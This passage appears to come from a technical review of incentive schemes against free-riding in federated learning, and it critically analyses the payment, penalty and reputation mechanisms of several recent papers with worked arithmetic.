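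Witt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, clients earn the most through honest effort as long as fewer than half of them deviate. They assume that each client makes either full effort or none. If most clients coordinated on invented answers, they would agree more often than honest clients and earn more.

*Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) also bases pay on a score, using a two-stage Stackelberg game. It attributes free-riding to rewards based on the shared model's accuracy, and argues that clients won't free-ride in its game because the game has a Nash equilibrium. But free-riding can itself be a Nash equilibrium, as it is when ten participants pool their data without rewards.

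*FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) penalises a client for using less data than it would use to train alone. The server calculates that amount of data from the client's reported cost, so a client could avoid the penalty by claiming high costs. To prevent this, the server randomly puts clients into groups of three after training and gives a prize in each group to the client whose reported cost is between the other two. A client that knows nothing about the others' costs does best to report its own cost truthfully.

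A client that knows its costs are unusually low does better by lying about them. If 90% of clients have higher costs, claiming the median cost instead of its true cost raises its chance of winning from 18% to 50%. In their experiments, Bornstein and colleagues drew rival costs from a distribution centred on each client's true cost, so honest reporting was best by construction. Their penalty also requires the server to know how much data each client actually used.

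### Charging for downloads

In asynchronous federated learning, the server updates the model without waiting for slow clients, so clients upload at different times and hold different versions. A client that keeps downloading and rarely contributes is then harder to notice. At the AAAI conference in 2026, Pan, Lu and colleagues, in *OPTION*, proposed that clients pay for each download. In each round, the server sets a download fee and an upload reward for each client, subject to three conditions:

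- The fee must be at least the estimated cost of producing the improvement that the client is missing.
- The reward must cover the fee and the client's costs.
- Total rewards minus total fees must stay within the server's budget.

The server moves first, as in a Stackelberg game, but Pan and colleagues do not derive a Stackelberg equilibrium. They assume that a client's probability of uploading rises in proportion to its payoff, whereas a client playing a best response would upload whenever doing so was profitable. The server sets prices round by round and keeps a tally of past violations of each condition, which raises the penalty for further violations.

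OPTION charges every client to download, and only those that upload earn the money back. It does not identify free-riders, but a client that never uploads pays at least what it would have cost to produce the improvement.

The harder case is a client that uploads something worthless, like the phone user who sends invented readings, because the algorithm rewards uploads without testing them. Suppose training costs 10 and the fee is 30. An honest client then needs a reward of at least 40 to break even, but at 40 a client that skips the training gains 10. If the server tested uploads and refused to pay for bad ones, honest clients would do at least as well as cheaters as long as it caught at least 10/40 = 25% of bad uploads. The fee works like a deposit that clients recover by contributing. Without it, a reward of 10 would cover an honest client's cost, but the server would have to catch every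 bad upload.

Pan and colleagues prove a limit on the model's error after T rounds and a limit on violations of the three conditions. The second limit shrinks roughly as 1/√T. They also derive formulas for the best fee and reward when payoffs are linear. None of these results shows that free-riding is unprofitable. The limit on violations cannot hold as printed, because it approaches zero as T grows, while the tally for the fee condition starts above zero and never falls. The payoff used to derive the price formulas adds a client's transmission cost instead of subtracting it, so clients with higher costs appear more willing to upload.

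Pan and colleagues compared OPTION with three earlier methods in experiments with 80 clients and 200 rounds. The table shows the average accuracy of the clients' models.

| Data set | OPTION | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 93.4% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 81.7% | 73.3% |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 32.9% | 29.3% |

The smallest improvement Pan and colleagues report is 3.01%, a relative figure for a difference of 2.7 percentage points. Clients also uploaded at least 24% more updates. Pan and colleagues measured free-riding by tracking the gap between fees and estimated costs and by counting the clients that did not upload, but neither measure shows how much a free-rider would earn.

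### Reputation instead of a leader

Huynh, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory*, object that early incentive schemes, such as Stackelberg games, assume perfect rationality and a server that can observe everything. The two schemes they describe as examples are evolutionary games, in which players adapt over time, but the objection does apply to much of the work above. Sarikaya and Ercetin's server needs every worker's costs and the amount of computing power each one used, and FEDBUD's server has to rely on what clients report.

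Huynh and colleagues remove the server. They place 2,500 clients on a grid, where each exchanges models with four neighbours. A client either cooperates by sharing the model it has trained or defects by returning only what it received. Write G for the gain in model quality from an exchange. With their settings, a client's payoff from each neighbour is

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
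|---|---|---|
| Client cooperates | aG − 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Client defects | bG − 3.5 | 0 |

Training costs 3 and communication costs 0.5. The factor a is above 1 because cooperation benefits both sides. The share of the gain that a free-rider gets is b, which is between 0 and 1.

Clients don't calculate a best response. From time to time, each compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen neighbour and copies the neighbour's strategy with probability

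1/(1 + exp(−0.3 × (neighbour's payoff − own payoff)))

A client has an 82% chance of copying a neighbour that earned 5 more than it did, and an 18% chance of copying one that earned 5 less.

Each client also has a reputation score between 0.5 and 1.5. The score starts at 1, rises by 0.1 when the client cooperates and falls by 0.1 when the client defects. It multiplies the client's gains and divides its losses. Two defectors who meet also incur a reputation penalty.

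In simulations, half of the clients cooperated at the start. Without reputation, cooperation fell below 5%, because G shrinks as the model improves and no longer covers the costs. With reputation, almost all clients cooperated, and average accuracy was about 82% instead of 70%. Huynh and colleagues also report that the variance of accuracy between clients fell from 0.40 to 0.002. Accuracy measured between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25, so these figures must use another scale. If accuracy was measured in percentage points, the standard deviation fell from about 0.6 to 0.04 points, which is small in both cases.

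In Huynh and colleagues' model, cooperation spreads even when G reaches zero, because defectors lose more than cooperators. A cooperator with the highest reputation then loses 3.5/1.5 = 2.3 per cooperating neighbour, while a defector with the lowest loses 3.5/0.5 = 7. The paper attributes lasting cooperation to a reputation bonus that outgrows the shrinking gains from training, but in its formulas reputation can't turn a loss into a gain. The model has no participation constraint, and real clients would stop training once G reached zero.

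A system without a server still needs a way to observe clients' work. Huynh and colleagues measure a client's contribution by how much worse the combined model becomes without it, for example on a shared test set. Someone must collect the updates, run the test and keep the scores. A client with a bad reputation could also return under a new identity with a reputation of 1, as peers in file-sharing networks do.

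The evolutionary model shows whether cooperation can spread from a mixed starting point, which an equilibrium calculation leaves out. It does not determine how much data a client supplies at a given price or how large a fine must be. The two approaches can be combined because clients that imitate one another also respond to fines. With a fine of 30 and a 30% chance of detection, the honest client in the earlier example earns 10 and a shirker earns 5 on average, so honest work spreads by imitation. If the chance of detection is only 10%, the shirker earns 15 and shirking spreads instead. The tipping point is again a 20% chance of detection, so the detection condition does not depend on perfect rationality, although it still requires a server that can recognise missing work.
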